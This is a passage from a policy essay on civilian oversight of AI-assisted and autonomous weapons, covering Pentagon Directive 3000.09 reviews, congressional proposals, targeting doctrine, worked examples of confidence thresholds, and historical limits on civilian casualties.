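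Before development, the reviewers verify that the weapon's way of choosing targets accounts for the risk to people and things that are not targets, that a testing plan exists, and that lawyers have done a preliminary review. Before fielding, they verify that tests have shown how the weapon performs under realistic conditions and that engineers have demonstrated they can reprogram it quickly if it doesn't work as intended. Someone must also be monitoring for changes in the surroundings, the incoming data and the way troops use the weapon. A working group of policy staff, lawyers, testers, AI specialists and representatives of the Joint Staff advises the reviewers throughout.

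An approval covers only the circumstances that the reviewers considered. If the algorithms, missions, surroundings, target types or expected countermeasures change substantially, the weapon must go through both reviews again. Approval to attack warships at sea would not cover attacks on trucks in a city. This gives civilian officials a say in both whether a weapon exists and where commanders use it. They would have less say if commanders alone set a weapons-control level.

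Experts who spoke to Breaking Defense (2023) thought the 2023 revision had turned a vague review into a procedure people could follow. The revision lengthened the document from 15 pages to 24 and added a flowchart and the new working group, but it imposed no major new limits on developing autonomous weapons. Human Rights Watch (2023) called the revision an inadequate response to the ethical and legal problems that such weapons raise. These judgements are compatible because a clear procedure makes it easier to approve a weapon as well as to refuse one.

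### Weapons and software outside the review

Much of what the armed forces use never reaches the three reviewers. A few examples show how the directive sorts different systems:

| System | Does the directive apply? | Is senior review required? |
|---|---|---|
| Drone sent to attack any tank of a certain model in an area | yes | yes |
| Drone sent to attack one formation of tanks that an operator has chosen | yes | no |
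| Crewed ship's gun that fires at incoming missiles by itself while a sailor can stop it | yes | no |
| Device that jams enemy drones by itself | yes | no |
| Software that recommends targets to an officer | not on the usual reading | no |
| Program that attacks computer networks by itself | no | no |

The exemption for a ship's gun is easy to justify, because the crew has seconds to respond and the gun fires at missiles. A similar exemption covers supervised weapons that defend bases, crewed vehicles or deployed drones, if they fire at objects, not people. The directive has never covered cyber weapons. Michael Horowitz, who then ran the responsible Pentagon office, told DefenseScoop (2023) that other policies governed them.

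The distinction between the two drones is more awkward, because a weapon escapes senior review if none of its modes of operation is "intended" to be autonomous. Both drones could run nearly the same software, with only the instructions to the operator keeping one of them out of review. The directive prohibits commanders from using an exempt weapon autonomously without approval, but compliance depends on a commander in the field remembering how the directive defines "autonomous".

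The directive's largest gap is decision-support systems, given how the United States fights now. It excludes autonomous or semi-autonomous systems "that are not weapon systems", and officials usually take "weapon system" to mean the drone or missile that does the damage. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* (2026) calls this a mistake. In the directive, autonomy depends on whether a person chooses the target, so the same test could apply to software that directs many drones at once. CSIS would extend the definition to any such software that can select and engage targets without an operator.

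That would close less of the gap than it seems to. If Maven counted as a weapon system, it would be a semi-autonomous one, because an officer approves each strike it recommends. Its developers would have to meet the directive's standards for testing and clear displays, which would be an improvement, but the three senior reviewers would still never see it. The directive would probably have changed nothing in Barisha, because a commander ordered the attack.

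In *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, Tan (2026) would settle for updating the definitions. There is reason to be cautious about stretching them. The main risk with decision support lies in how people use it, so testing the software alone would measure the wrong thing. A useful rule for Maven would require testing officers and software together, at the pace expected in war.

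Targeting software comes under a 2021 Pentagon memo that sets six tenets for responsible AI, including continuous monitoring. In October the Government Accountability Office, which investigates for Congress, published a survey of officials working on ten AI projects, some of which identify targets automatically. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) summarises the findings. Four of the ten officials said their project's requirements did not align with the tenets, and three did not know whether anyone would keep monitoring the system after deployment. The division that teaches staff about the tenets had filled three of its ten authorised posts.

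The review sampled only ten of more than 300 projects, and some of those ten were at an early stage. Most teams had taken at least initial steps to follow the tenets. But Alissa Czyz, who directed the review, pointed out that the tenets come from a memo, not a binding instruction. Developers can therefore neglect the guidance for software that proposes thousands of targets, whereas a drone that chooses which tanks to attack needs the signatures of three senior officials.

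### The president's order to update the directive

President Trump's memorandum of June 2026, NSPM-11, gave the secretary of defense 90 days, until 3 September, to update Directive 3000.09, with yearly reviews to follow. By early December there was no public sign of a new version, and the 2023 text still seemed to be in force. The Department may have finished a revision without publishing it. If so, the defence committees in Congress should know, because a 2023 law requires the secretary to notify them of any change within 30 days and explain the reasons.

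The memorandum gives little detail about what the update should contain. According to the White House text, the update should ensure "the deliberate adoption of AI systems that respect the chain of command". The president describes that chain as running unbroken from the democratic process through civilian and military leaders to the troops, and he makes commanders and agency heads accountable at every level. However, the obligations in the accountability clause concern censorship, ideological bias, unlawful surveillance and Americans' civil liberties. The memorandum mentions harm to noncombatants only in its statement of purpose, as something AI can help minimise.

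The memorandum is more concrete about competence. It gave the secretary and the director of national intelligence 120 days to create a curriculum that teaches "relevant personnel" to use AI systems and keep up with what the newest ones can and cannot do. If political appointees count as relevant personnel, this comes close to the technical training that Risa Brooks thought they would need. The president also wanted standard methods for testing AI within the same 120 days, and plans for a national security test range.

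Senator Ruben Gallego, a Democrat from Arizona, responded within a week with a letter to Hegseth. Gallego (2026) asked what would reduce the risks if the update sped up fielding, shortened testing or limited commanders' ability to exercise judgement. One of his six questions, listed by the Office of Senator Gallego (2026), was whether the Department had considered that an enemy might deliberately provoke an accident with an autonomous weapon. If an accident happened in an allied country, the United States could lose its bases there or its right to fly over. A politician is well placed to raise this risk, which an engineer testing the weapon would be unlikely to think of.

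Senator Mike Rounds, a Republican from South Dakota, told NOTUS for *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* that a policy on AI would be outdated after six months. If he is right, a directive that officials review once a year will be out of date half the time. Horowitz, who had worked on the 2023 version, replied that he and his colleagues had written it to adapt to new technology. He has a point, because its definitions depend on what the operator does, not on how sophisticated the machine is. The requirement that an operator choose the target means the same thing for a 1980s radar seeker as for a neural network.

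A Department official gave NOTUS a different account, saying that under Directive 3000.09 a human operator "has always been in the loop". That is wrong, because the directive sets out how to get approval for weapons that choose their own targets. The official may have been describing current practice or simplifying for a reporter. But rules set in advance work only if the people applying them know what the rules require, and Directive 3000.09 is the best-known rule in the field.

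### Targeting doctrine that the public cannot read

The most important rules for decision support are in the targeting doctrine, which the Pentagon revised in April 2026 without announcing the change. Bloomberg obtained the document and described it in June, in an article that NDTV republished as *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*. In a new chapter on the future of targeting, the Pentagon expects a move from systems in which a person initiates each action to "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". It adds that the speed of war and rivals' progress may require the armed forces to adopt completely autonomous systems.

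The doctrine also warns commanders against relying too much on AI output without human oversight, and says they remain responsible for following the law of war and the rules of engagement. It includes new material on reducing harm to noncombatants. It acknowledges that relying on AI alone raises serious moral and legal problems that call for "unambiguous ethical guidelines", but it does not provide any.

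A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that the Department's AI does not select or strike targets autonomously and that a human is always in the loop "for critical operational decisions". This statement is consistent with the new chapter, which is about the future, but it does not specify who decides which decisions are critical. If software starts to initiate actions while people only watch, the officer's role changes from approving a strike to noticing in time that one should not happen. An elected leader or an appointee should decide whether to make that change. Bloomberg's account does not show whether one took part in the revision. The Joint Staff, a largely military body, answered questions about the revision and attributed it to a process that took several years.

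Secrecy makes this harder to defend as control through rules. Although the document is not classified, the newest public edition is from 2018. Voters cannot hold anyone to a rule they have never read, even if soldiers can follow it.

Allies also lack some of the procedures needed to apply their principles. An article on The Cove, an Australian Army website, identifies three different wordings of policy on human judgement among Australia's coalition partners. It then offers five draft procedures for individual units because formal doctrine does not yet provide them.

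### What the Senate committee wants to put into law

A defence secretary can rewrite the rules in Directive 3000.09, but if they became law, only Congress could change them. In June 2026 the Senate Armed Services Committee put much of the directive into its draft of the annual defence bill for fiscal year 2027. The text follows a bill by two Democrats, Jack Reed and Chris Coons, and the committee's Republican majority accepted it. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) sets out the main provisions.

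Operators would have to be able to supervise a system and to intervene or stop its actions. The system would need a fail-safe that returns it to manual control, and it would have to record the data and logic behind each choice of target. In Feaver's theory, such records make monitoring worthwhile. A separate repository would record failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. The records of near misses would be especially valuable because when a pilot breaks off an attack on a tractor, for example, there are no casualties and usually no investigation.

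The bill would also write the senior review into law and prohibit using AI for any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon. NOTUS reports that the bill would forbid the military to plan attacks with AI unless people exercise appropriate judgement. That clause could apply to decision-support systems, which the directive does not cover. Neither the committee nor the directive defines "appropriate".

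The supervision requirement may be stricter than the senators intended. The Congressional Research Service notes that the main military attraction of an autonomous weapon is that it can operate where jamming has cut communications. Nobody can supervise or stop a drone that is out of contact. Read literally, the bill would rule out the weapons for which autonomy is most useful, yet the same committee urged the Department to "maximize uses" of the technology. A built-in time limit or a boundary on the map might count as a way of terminating an attack, but the final wording would have to settle that.

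Congress may not agree on a final wording for some time. The House Armed Services Committee approved its own version of the bill in early June, according to Roll Call's *Fiscal 2027 NDAA approved by House Armed Services Committee* (2026). Defense Daily's *HASC Chair Rogers Casts Doubt On ‘Right To Repair’ Reform* reported that members were still working on a text both chambers could pass in the second half of November. Democrats had by then won control of both chambers from January, and Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026) named total defence spending and the response to renewed action against Iran as the main obstacles. The AI provisions were therefore still only a proposal at the start of December. If they do not pass, they could still return, since Democrats wrote most of the text and have promised close oversight of the Pentagon.

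### A new command and a faster way to buy

While Congress negotiated, Hegseth reorganised how the Department handles autonomous weapons. By early July he had ordered the creation of a portfolio manager for unmanned systems who reports directly to the Department's leadership (Williams 2026, *Under new management*). On 30 September he announced the Autonomous Warfare Command, which a four-star officer is to lead. The manager's office became responsible for planning the command, under the name Project Agincourt, and for advising on where the services should invest. National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt* predicts that this small office will have more influence over autonomous systems in the next few years than the command itself.

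Owen West, a former Marine and energy trader, runs the project with Max Strasiser, a serving Navy SEAL. In a memo of 30 November, they set targets of having a nominee to lead the command by 7 January and beginning initial operations by 1 October 2027 (Vincent, 2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*). They also planned to consult Congress in December about new legal powers. They wrote that if Congress does not act, the secretary "can delegate available authorities as necessary". They may need this option, because Defense Daily's *Pentagon Sets Milestones For Establishing AUTOWARCOM, As NDAA Support Looks Tenuous* describes the command's support in the defence bill as weak.

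In an October letter quoted in MeriTalk's *Pentagon Details New Acquisition Model for Autonomous Warfare*, West and Strasiser promised that new systems "will not be declared ready on paper" and that "competitions, exercises and combat performance" would determine which systems grow and which they cut.

This is a fair complaint about reviews that reward good paperwork, and a drone's failure in front of soldiers is hard to explain away. But using a weapon in combat counts as fielding under Directive 3000.09, even if the weapon is a prototype. If it chooses its own targets and no exemption applies, the three officials must approve it before anyone can collect evidence of its combat performance. The two approaches are therefore compatible only if exercises provide enough evidence for that approval. Combat records are also biased, because crews can see hits and count destroyed vehicles but often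 cannot find out who was inside.

The Senate version of the defence bill would authorise a similar command and put it in charge of operational testing. An organisation whose purpose is to spread autonomous weapons would then also be judging them.

Officials can also change a rule's effect by deciding who has to justify their decisions. Vincent (2026) reports in *Hegseth issues 'corrected copy' of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance* that the Department issued a memo in the autumn on weapons that shoot down or disable drones, and that Hegseth sent out a corrected copy in November. The official summary appears in The St Kitts Nevis Observer's *Department of War Accelerates Counter-UAS Employment to Defend American Airspace Sovereignty*. Anyone who refuses a request to use such a weapon must document the reasons and send them to a central task force. Approvers must treat delay as an operational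 risk, and legal reviews should generally take no more than 10 days. This seems reasonable for defences against drones, because a drone can kill troops while they wait for approval. For weapons that attack people, the same approach would press officials to approve requests they did not fully understand.

### Judging the tests

Even with rules set in advance, civilian officials still need the competence to judge test results, but they need it at the approval stage rather than at the time of a strike.

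Consider a developer who reports 300 trials of an autonomous weapon without a single attack on the wrong target. (The figures here are invented.) If the weapon's real error rate were 1 percent, the chance of 300 clean trials would be

0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05, or about 5 percent.

An error rate above 1 percent is therefore unlikely. But a weapon that errs 0.5 percent of the time would still pass all 300 trials with a probability of 0.995³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.22. Over 13,000 attacks, as in the Iran war, it would hit the wrong target about 65 times. Showing with the same confidence that the error rate is below 0.1 percent would take about 3,000 clean trials. These calculations assume that the trials resemble the war. Even 3,000 clean trials over a desert range would reveal little about how the weapon would perform in a city in the rain, or against an enemy who parks rocket launchers beside school buses.

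An undersecretary does not have to do this calculation, but needs to know that someone should, and to be suspicious of a summary that reports "no failures" without the number of attempts. A sensible civilian with a good tester can manage that. The reply to the competence objection is that officials can get technical help far more easily at this stage, when they have months, than during a strike.

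The directive relies largely on the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation to give the three officials the technical knowledge they need. The director's office checks whether weapons work in realistic conditions and decides what data to collect after fielding. The Senate committee would also have it check that autonomous systems perform as expected. The Pentagon's 2027 budget request would cut the office's funding by two-thirds, according to the Arms Control Association. Congress may refuse the cut, but if it goes through, the three officials will know less about the weapons they are asked to approve.

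### Waivers

The deputy secretary of defense can waive the senior review for "urgent military need" if any of the officials who would conduct it requests a waiver. The directive does not define urgent need or set an expiry date for waivers, whereas the exceptions for companies in NSPM-11 last one year. Officials could also easily justify a claim of urgency during a war, when the review would be most inconvenient.

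Supporters of the directive can answer that the waiver is narrow. It removes the need for the three signatures but not the requirements for testing, legal review and human judgement. One named civilian has to grant it, and the defence act for fiscal year 2026 requires that Congress be told about every waiver. Without the waiver, a commander who needed a new weapon in a crisis and had no lawful way to get it might ignore the rule.

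Outsiders cannot tell how often any of this happens. A Pentagon spokesperson told DefenseScoop (2023) that the Department could not comment on the review of any particular weapon. Congress should learn more, because until 2029 the secretary must send it an annual report on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons.

A secretary who dislikes a rule can also replace it. Hegseth, whom the president ordered to rewrite the directive, told SpaceX employees in January that the risks of moving too slowly "outweigh the impacts of imperfect alignment". Replacing the rule would be consistent with civilian control, because a civilian official would be changing a civilian rule, as Feaver's right to be wrong allows. But unless Congress has fixed a rule in law, it protects noncombatants only as well as the officials who can change it want it to.

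### Changes after approval

Unlike a missile, an AI targeting model may change after it passes its tests, because developers retrain it on new images. Even without retraining, its performance can fall when the enemy's camouflage changes or when the weather changes, as happened in the 18th Airborne Corps.

The 2023 directive provides for this by requiring monitoring after fielding, fresh tests when the software changes, and a new senior review when the changes are substantial. It also requires developers to show that they can reprogram a weapon rapidly. Senior review and rapid reprogramming are both sensible requirements, but they conflict. Troops whose drone has begun to confuse ambulances with command vehicles need a correction within days. A full review of the corrected version would take much longer, so there will be pressure to call the correction minor.

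Small changes can also add up. A team that updates a model every week will have changed it 52 times in a year, and may never make an update large enough to trigger a review. The directive covers these cumulative changes, if officials enforce it, because the current model is compared with the version they approved, not with last week's. Someone then has to keep the approved version and rerun its original tests on the current one. A secretary could demand those results every few months without knowing how to retrain a model.

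## Are the settings of a targeting system technical or political choices?

Rerunning a model's original tests shows whether its error rates have changed, but not whether the original rates were acceptable. The four schools disagree about who should judge this. Much of their disagreement is about whether choosing a confidence threshold is a technical matter, which Huntington's followers could leave to officers, or a political one.

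### Prediction and judgement

In *Artificial Intelligence in War* (2020), economist Avi Goldfarb and Jon Lindsay, an international relations scholar and former naval intelligence officer, divide a decision into data, prediction, judgement and action. They use "prediction" in the statistical sense of filling in missing information, so it includes recognising a truck in a photograph as well as forecasting where the truck will go. Judgement means deciding what the possible outcomes are worth. For example, a weather model can give the chance of rain, but whether to take an umbrella depends on how much a person minds getting wet compared with carrying the umbrella.

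In *Prediction and Judgment*, Goldfarb and Lindsay (2022) conclude that AI makes people more important in war. Machine learning makes prediction easier, and they expect this to raise the demand for judgement, just as cheaper bread raises the demand for butter. In their account, the supreme act of military judgement is to specify objectives and limits, including the rules of engagement.

Authority tends to move to the top when people can spell out a judgement in advance, because one decision then covers many cases. If the cases vary too much for that, people lower down have to decide each one. Houston Cantwell, a retired brigadier general, described such a case to Air & Space Forces Magazine. In 2010 he was flying over an Army convoy in Afghanistan when it came under fire from buildings in a town. The rules allowed him to bomb the buildings, but he and his wingman saw that the fire was doing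 little damage and held off. A gunship with more suitable weapons arrived 15 minutes later.

A confidence threshold is closer to the first kind, because somebody sets it once and the software applies it to everyone it screens. That strengthens the case for civilian control, since a secretary can set the threshold even if they cannot review 13,000 strikes.

*War Is from Mars, AI Is from Venus* (Lindsay, 2023) focuses on the institutions around AI rather than the machines. Commercial AI works well because companies have steady supplies of data and broadly agree about what they want. In war, the enemy hides and lies, and people on the same side disagree about the aim. Lindsay examines eight conditions that favour machine learning, taken from work by Erik Brynjolfsson and Tom Mitchell, and finds most of them hard to meet in combat. One is that the pattern a model learns should not change quickly,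 so if AI speeds up war, it undermines a condition for its own success. Lindsay thinks armies can more easily meet another condition, tolerance for error, but he adds that how much error to tolerate is a matter of judgement.

If Lindsay is right, a targeting model's accuracy depends on the staff who keep its records and the clarity of the orders behind it. Civilian officials control budgets and orders, so they would have more influence over accuracy than they might suppose. They also have a reason for humility, since Lindsay thinks these arrangements are so complex that most policymakers find it hard to evaluate claims about military AI.

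### What better models do to the argument

Some of Lindsay's technical claims are out of date. In 2023 he called artificial general intelligence "still just science fiction" and joked that war at machine speed would always be ten years away. He also doubted that AI could handle tasks that need long chains of reasoning, background knowledge and common sense. Language models now do many such tasks well. In a March 2026 article republished by Georgia Tech (2026), Lindsay described how Claude had helped American planners prioritize targets in Iran, where US forces struck 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours.

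A current model can also rank outcomes and give reasons for its ranking, which looks much like judgement. Lindsay still holds that AI systems have no preferences of their own. But a model that refuses a request, as Claude has, at least behaves as if it preferred one outcome to another. In an earlier Georgia Tech release, Lindsay left the question more open, wondering when people would automate judgement and whether parts of it would resist automation.

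The distinction holds if it is about authority. A model's ranking of outcomes reflects choices a company made in training, and voters can dismiss neither the model nor the company. Lindsay (2024) says in *The More Dismal Science* that AI cannot decide what is worth killing and dying for. The claim that AI should not decide this would be easier to defend, and it would still hold if the models improved further.

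### One model at two thresholds

Suppose that a model screens 100,000 people, of whom 500 are fighters. (All the figures here are invented.) Staff can run it at either of two thresholds:

| | Looser threshold | Stricter threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Fighters found | 450 (90%) | 300 (60%) |
| Fighters missed | 50 | 200 |
| Others wrongly flagged | 995 (1% of 99,500) | about 100 (0.1%) |
| Share of flags that are correct | 450 / 1,445 ≈ 31% | 300 / 400 ≈ 75% |

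At the looser threshold, the model wrongly flags only 1 percent of noncombatants, yet more than two thirds of the people it flags are noncombatants. Noncombatants outnumber fighters 199 to 1, so even this small error rate produces more false flags than there are fighters. The model classifies 98,955 of the 100,000 people correctly, so a salesman could truthfully call this setting 99 percent accurate, but software that never flagged anyone would classify 99,500 correctly.

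So far this is arithmetic, and any competent analyst would get the same answers. Choosing between the columns is different. Moving from the stricter threshold to the looser one finds 150 more fighters and wrongly flags about 895 more people. The looser one is therefore better only if

150 × (cost of missing a fighter) > 895 × (cost of wrongly flagging someone),

which means that missing a fighter must be about six times as bad as a wrong flag. Intelligence officers can estimate what the missed fighters might do. They cannot find in any data set how much risk to a stranger is worth accepting to protect a soldier.

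Choosing the setting with the fewest errors requires someone to decide that missing a fighter is as bad as wrongly flagging a farmer. An engineer might propose the stricter setting on this seemingly neutral basis, because it makes about 300 errors, compared with 1,045 for the looser one.

A wrong flag also does far less harm if an analyst spends an afternoon studying the person and clears him than if a missile strike follows. The Army's goal implies a pace of 72 seconds per flag. At that pace, checking the looser list takes about 29 hours of work, and checking the stricter list takes eight. An official who loosens the threshold without adding staff has probably also reduced the time spent on each check.

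### Thirty deaths in Iraq

Civilian officials have openly set limits of this sort before, though in other units. For the 2003 invasion of Iraq, the limit was about 30 expected noncombatant deaths. Marc Garlasco, then the Pentagon's chief of high-value targeting, explained in Salon's *When is an accidental civilian death not an accident?* (2007) that Donald Rumsfeld or President Bush had to personally approve a strike expected to kill 30 noncombatants, but neither had to know about strikes below that number. Human Rights Watch, which investigated the air war on the ground, gives the reported limit as "more than thirty".

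In January 2003 about 300 targets were over the limit, according to Garlasco. The Air Force changed the size of the bombs, their fuses and the angle of attack, and got the total down to about 25. No politician needed to understand fuses for this to happen, because Rumsfeld had made some strikes more trouble to approve, which gave the people who did understand them a reason to look for a less deadly method.

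It was a much weaker test of the strikes that did reach Washington. Garlasco says officials approved all but two, which targeted buildings housing foreign journalists. A senior Central Command official told Human Rights Watch that staff briefed officials all the way up to Bush on these targets and that American forces hit 20 of them.

An official who limits the expected deaths from each strike also does not limit how many people the campaign can kill in total. If each of the roughly 275 reworked targets had carried an estimate of 29 deaths, just under the threshold of 30, the total would have been nearly 8,000 and no strike would have needed Rumsfeld's signature. Nothing like that seems to have happened. Human Rights Watch found that in most cases the bombing, especially of targets planned well in advance, did little harm to noncombatants.

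The rule also depended on the estimates. The computer models used outdated figures for population density, and for some hurried strikes on Iraqi leaders, staff made no adequate estimates. Planners often located these men by their satellite phones, which gave a position accurate only to within 100 metres, an area of about 31,400 square metres. American forces made 50 such strikes and killed none of the leaders they were after. The four strikes that Human Rights Watch researched killed 42 noncombatants. A Central Command official called the process for assessing strikes "broken" because it could not keep up with the fighting, so a secretary had little warning that the method was failing.

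Later limits were lower, and by 2007 the sign-off rules for Iraq and Afghanistan were classified. Common Dreams (2016), an opinion site relaying a USA Today report, wrote that the commander in Iraq and Syria could order strikes expected to kill up to 10 noncombatants without asking Central Command.

### "Near certainty" since 2013

President Obama set a limit in words. In 2013 he issued a policy for strikes on terrorist suspects outside areas of active hostilities, which the White House's *U.S. Policy Standards and Procedures for the Use of Force* summarised for the public. It required "near certainty" that the target was present and near certainty that no noncombatant would be injured or killed. The White House's full guidance also required near certainty that the person was in fact the lawful target. His successors kept some of this and changed the rest:

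| Rules | Certainty about the target | Certainty that noncombatants will not be harmed | Who approves |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2013, Obama | near certainty of identity and presence | near certainty | officials at the most senior levels |
| 2017, Trump | looser, exact wording censored | near certainty, with approved variations | more authority for regional commanders |
| 2022, Biden | near certainty of membership in the group, standard for identity censored | near certainty, unless the president approves a variance | president, for named people |
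| Since January 2025, Trump | the 2017 rules | the 2017 rules | more authority for commanders |

The public can read only parts of the White House's *Principles, Standards, and Procedures for Direct Action Against Terrorist Targets* (2017) and President Biden's *Presidential Policy Memorandum Governing Direct Action Counterterrorism Operations* (2022), and only because the ACLU and others sued. Trump rescinded Biden's memorandum on 30 January 2025. The 2017 rules were again the framework when the White House published its *Report on the Legal and Policy Frameworks* in February 2026.

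According to CBS News' *Trump eases rules on military raids and airstrikes*, Hegseth signed a directive that eased limits on commanders and widened the range of people they could target. An official told Air Force Times that the change was partly a response to military leaders' complaints that the Biden White House was too involved in approving strikes and too slow (*Trump administration eases restrictions on military airstrikes*, 2025).

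The standard for protecting noncombatants has remained "near certainty" under three presidents, while almost all the surrounding rules have changed. A former official recalled on a Just Security podcast that the Obama administration exempted its campaigns in Iraq and Syria from the policy. All these rules are for counterterrorism, not for a war against a state such as Iran. An official who hears that the standard is "near certainty" therefore has to ask where it applies and who can make exceptions.

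The certainty required about the target is the closest equivalent to a model's confidence threshold, and the government censored it in the 2017 and 2022 versions. The New York Times inferred from the length of the gap in Biden's version that the missing words were probably "reasonable certainty", which is one level lower.

Neither phrase has a number attached. If "near certainty" means being right 95 percent of the time, the model in the example above could wrongly flag only about 16 people for every 300 fighters it found, or one noncombatant in 6,300. If it means 99 percent, the limit is about three people. Analysts can add other evidence, so the software doesn't have to meet the standard alone. But two honest engineers could still build quite different systems from the same presidential order.

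Another setting in Obama's policy is who counts as a combatant. According to a footnote, the government does not treat every man of military age near a target as one. A developer who labelled all such men as combatants in the training images would raise the share of flags scored as correct without improving the software.

The history is fairly good evidence that these choices are political. The rules changed when the presidency changed hands, and military leaders and presidents argued about them in terms of speed, risk and values. The evidence isn't conclusive, since the 2017 text also cites a changing terrorist threat, which is a factual claim. The law also limits the choice. Just Security's *“Reasonable Certainty” vs “Near Certainty” in Military Targeting* argues that the law of war may itself require something close to the stricter standard in the situations the policy was meant for. If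 so, neither officers nor politicians could lawfully choose a much looser standard in those situations.

### Four questions for an official

An official without technical training can direct a system like this by asking four questions and knowing what a bad answer sounds like.

1. How many of the people or objects that we screen are real targets? This is the base rate. With 5,000 fighters among the 100,000, 83 percent of the flags at the looser threshold would be correct. With 50, only 4 percent would be. "The model is 99 percent accurate" does not answer the question, whereas "we don't know, but probably between 200 and 1,000" does.

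2. If we loosen the setting to find one more target, how many other people do we flag, and what happens to them? The answer in the example is six. An officer who can't give even a rough figure has chosen a setting without knowing what it costs.

3. Where did you test it, and against whom? The computer scientist David Parnas raised this in the 1980s, when he resigned from a panel advising on President Reagan's missile defence programme. Lindsay quotes his objection that nobody can write such software without assumptions about the enemy's weapons, and that the enemy can change some of them on the day of battle. A good answer describes the conditions in which the model did worst.

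4. How old are the records, and who last checked them? The school in Minab had operated openly for more than a decade before American missiles hit it, according to an investigation summarised in Common Dreams' *Deep-Dive Investigation Examines Minab School Bombing*.

An official who asks these questions may still get wrong answers, and an officer under pressure may not know that his answers are wrong. It helps to put the questions to a tester who works for neither the developer nor the command. Asking is useful only if the official is prepared to act on the answers.

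### What to leave to the experts

Most settings of a targeting system are technical, and a defense secretary should not decide them. How to train the model, which sensors to combine, which fuse to use for a given effect, and whether a score of 0.9 means the system is right nine times in ten are questions with better and worse answers that do not depend on anyone's values.

Other settings are both technical and political. Users of Palantir's search tool, for instance, choose the search radius and how many times to repeat the check. The minimum radius depends on physics, because a large bomb throws fragments further than a small one. Searching beyond that minimum, or checking again an hour later, is more cautious but takes more time, and how much caution to take depends on how bad people think a mistake would be.

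Officials would often be wrong to set the threshold itself, since the right one changes with the weather and the neighbourhood. They could instead require that at least, say, 75 percent of flags be correct. Staff would then use the looser threshold in the district with 5,000 fighters and the stricter one in the district with 500. In the district with 50, only 23 percent of flags would be correct even at the stricter threshold, so staff could not use the model to propose targets there. Officers would still make the technical decision as conditions change, but within a limit chosen by someone accountable to voters. The rule's weakness is that staff have to estimate the number of fighters, and a commander who wants more targets has a motive to guess high.

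General Deptula's view of a war with China shows how easily technical and political claims can be mixed. He told Air & Space Forces Magazine that he would not use tools like Palantir's in such a war, with thousands or tens of thousands of targets a day, and that China's rocket commander would be in a deep bunker with no noncombatants around. The claim about the bunker is a prediction that experts can check. A defence official disputed part of it, noting that Chinese jamming could send weapons off course into places where people live. The claim about the tools includes a judgement that speed would matter more than an extra check, and Deptula is entitled to hold that view but not to decide the question for everyone else.

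### What would settle the dispute

In early 2025 Hegseth asked the heads of the military's commands about cutting a programme that places specialists in headquarters to help prevent harm to civilians. All of them wanted to keep it in some form, according to ProPublica's *Top Commanders Told Hegseth Not to Cut Civilian Protection Program, Poll Showed* (2026). Central Command, which had 16 of these specialists, warned in a memo that cuts would bring "an increased risk of target misidentification". Hegseth gutted the programme anyway, though the Pentagon may now partly revive it.

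If Hegseth accepted the commanders' warning and thought the risk worth taking, he made a political judgement that was his to make. If he did not believe that misidentification would increase, he overruled experts on a matter of fact. The public record doesn't show which he did. An official required to write down the expected error rate before making the cut would have had to show which it was.

Researchers could get better evidence by giving officers, political appointees and ordinary citizens the same table of errors and asking each to pick a threshold. If their choices were close, it would matter little who set the threshold, and leaving the decision to officers would save time. If officers agreed with one another but differed from everyone else, elected officials would have a strong reason to decide, unless the gap closed once the others learned what officers know about missed targets.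 If officers disagreed widely among themselves, that would also count against treating the threshold as professional knowledge.

Lindsay thinks that loose rules of engagement probably did more than automation bias to raise the death toll in Gaza. If that is generally true, casualties should change more when officials change the rules than when engineers change the software. Researchers could test this with strike records, but they would need to know, for each period, the threshold, the rules in force, the number of flags and strikes, and how many turned out to be mistakes.

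Those records are getting scarcer. The Pentagon scrapped a records database when it cut its civilian-protection staff, and it developed an AI assistant to speed up the remaining work, as Turse (2026) reports in *Hegseth's War Department Slashed Civilian Protection Staff, Brought in AI Assessments*. The Pentagon still publishes a count of civilian deaths, but the 2025 figure, reported in CBS News' *U.S. military operations killed 153 civilians last year, Pentagon says* (2026), leaves out everyone killed in the strikes on boats in the Caribbean and the Pacific. Officials also cannot learn from a total of deaths how many of the targets were mistakes, or whether a stricter setting would have prevented those mistakes.

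## Does military experience make civilian officials better at directing force?

With records of which strikes were mistakes, researchers could also tell whether officials who had served in the military chose better targets than officials who had not. They don't have those records, so they have studied whether countries threaten or use force at all, a decision that leaves a public record.

### Veterans and the start of wars

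Scholars of international relations have tended to think that soldiers are slower than politicians to start a fight, because soldiers know what fighting is like. *Speak softly and carry a big stick?* (Gelpi and Feaver, 2002) tested this idea on the United States from 1816 to 1992. It compared the share of veterans in the executive branch and Congress with the country's record of militarized disputes, in which one state threatens, displays or uses force against another. The United States was less likely to start a dispute when the share of veterans was higher, but it used more force in the disputes it did start.

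Opinion surveys help explain the pattern. In *Choosing Your Battles* (2004), Feaver and Gelpi found that civilian leaders who had never served were more willing to send troops for causes such as human rights, and to escalate gradually. Officers preferred to reserve force for traditional threats and then use it decisively, and veterans held similar views. Andrew Bacevich, a historian and retired Army colonel, reviewed the book for the Independent Institute. He quoted its prediction that a political elite with fewer veterans would bring "many more Kosovos, Haitis, and Rwandas", but was not fully persuaded. Rwanda fits that list poorly because the United States mostly stayed out during the genocide there.

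The share of veterans in Washington is also a crude measure. It changes slowly and rises after big wars, so its effects are hard to separate from those of other differences between decades.

Comparing leaders from many countries avoids some of these problems. Horowitz and Stam (2014), in *How Prior Military Experience Influences the Future Militarized Behavior of Leaders*, collected the backgrounds of more than 2,500 heads of state from 1875 to 2004, with data on disputes up to 2001. They counted leaders as having combat experience if they had deployed to a combat zone and risked being killed by the enemy. The table gives the chance that a leader started a dispute in a given year, before and after adjusting for factors such as the country's power, its political system and whether another state had recently challenged it.

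| Leader's background | Simple share | After adjustment |
|---|---|---|
| No military service | 14% | 12% |
| Service with combat | 22% | 13% |
| Service without combat | 24% | 18% |
| Former rebel | 22% | 17% |

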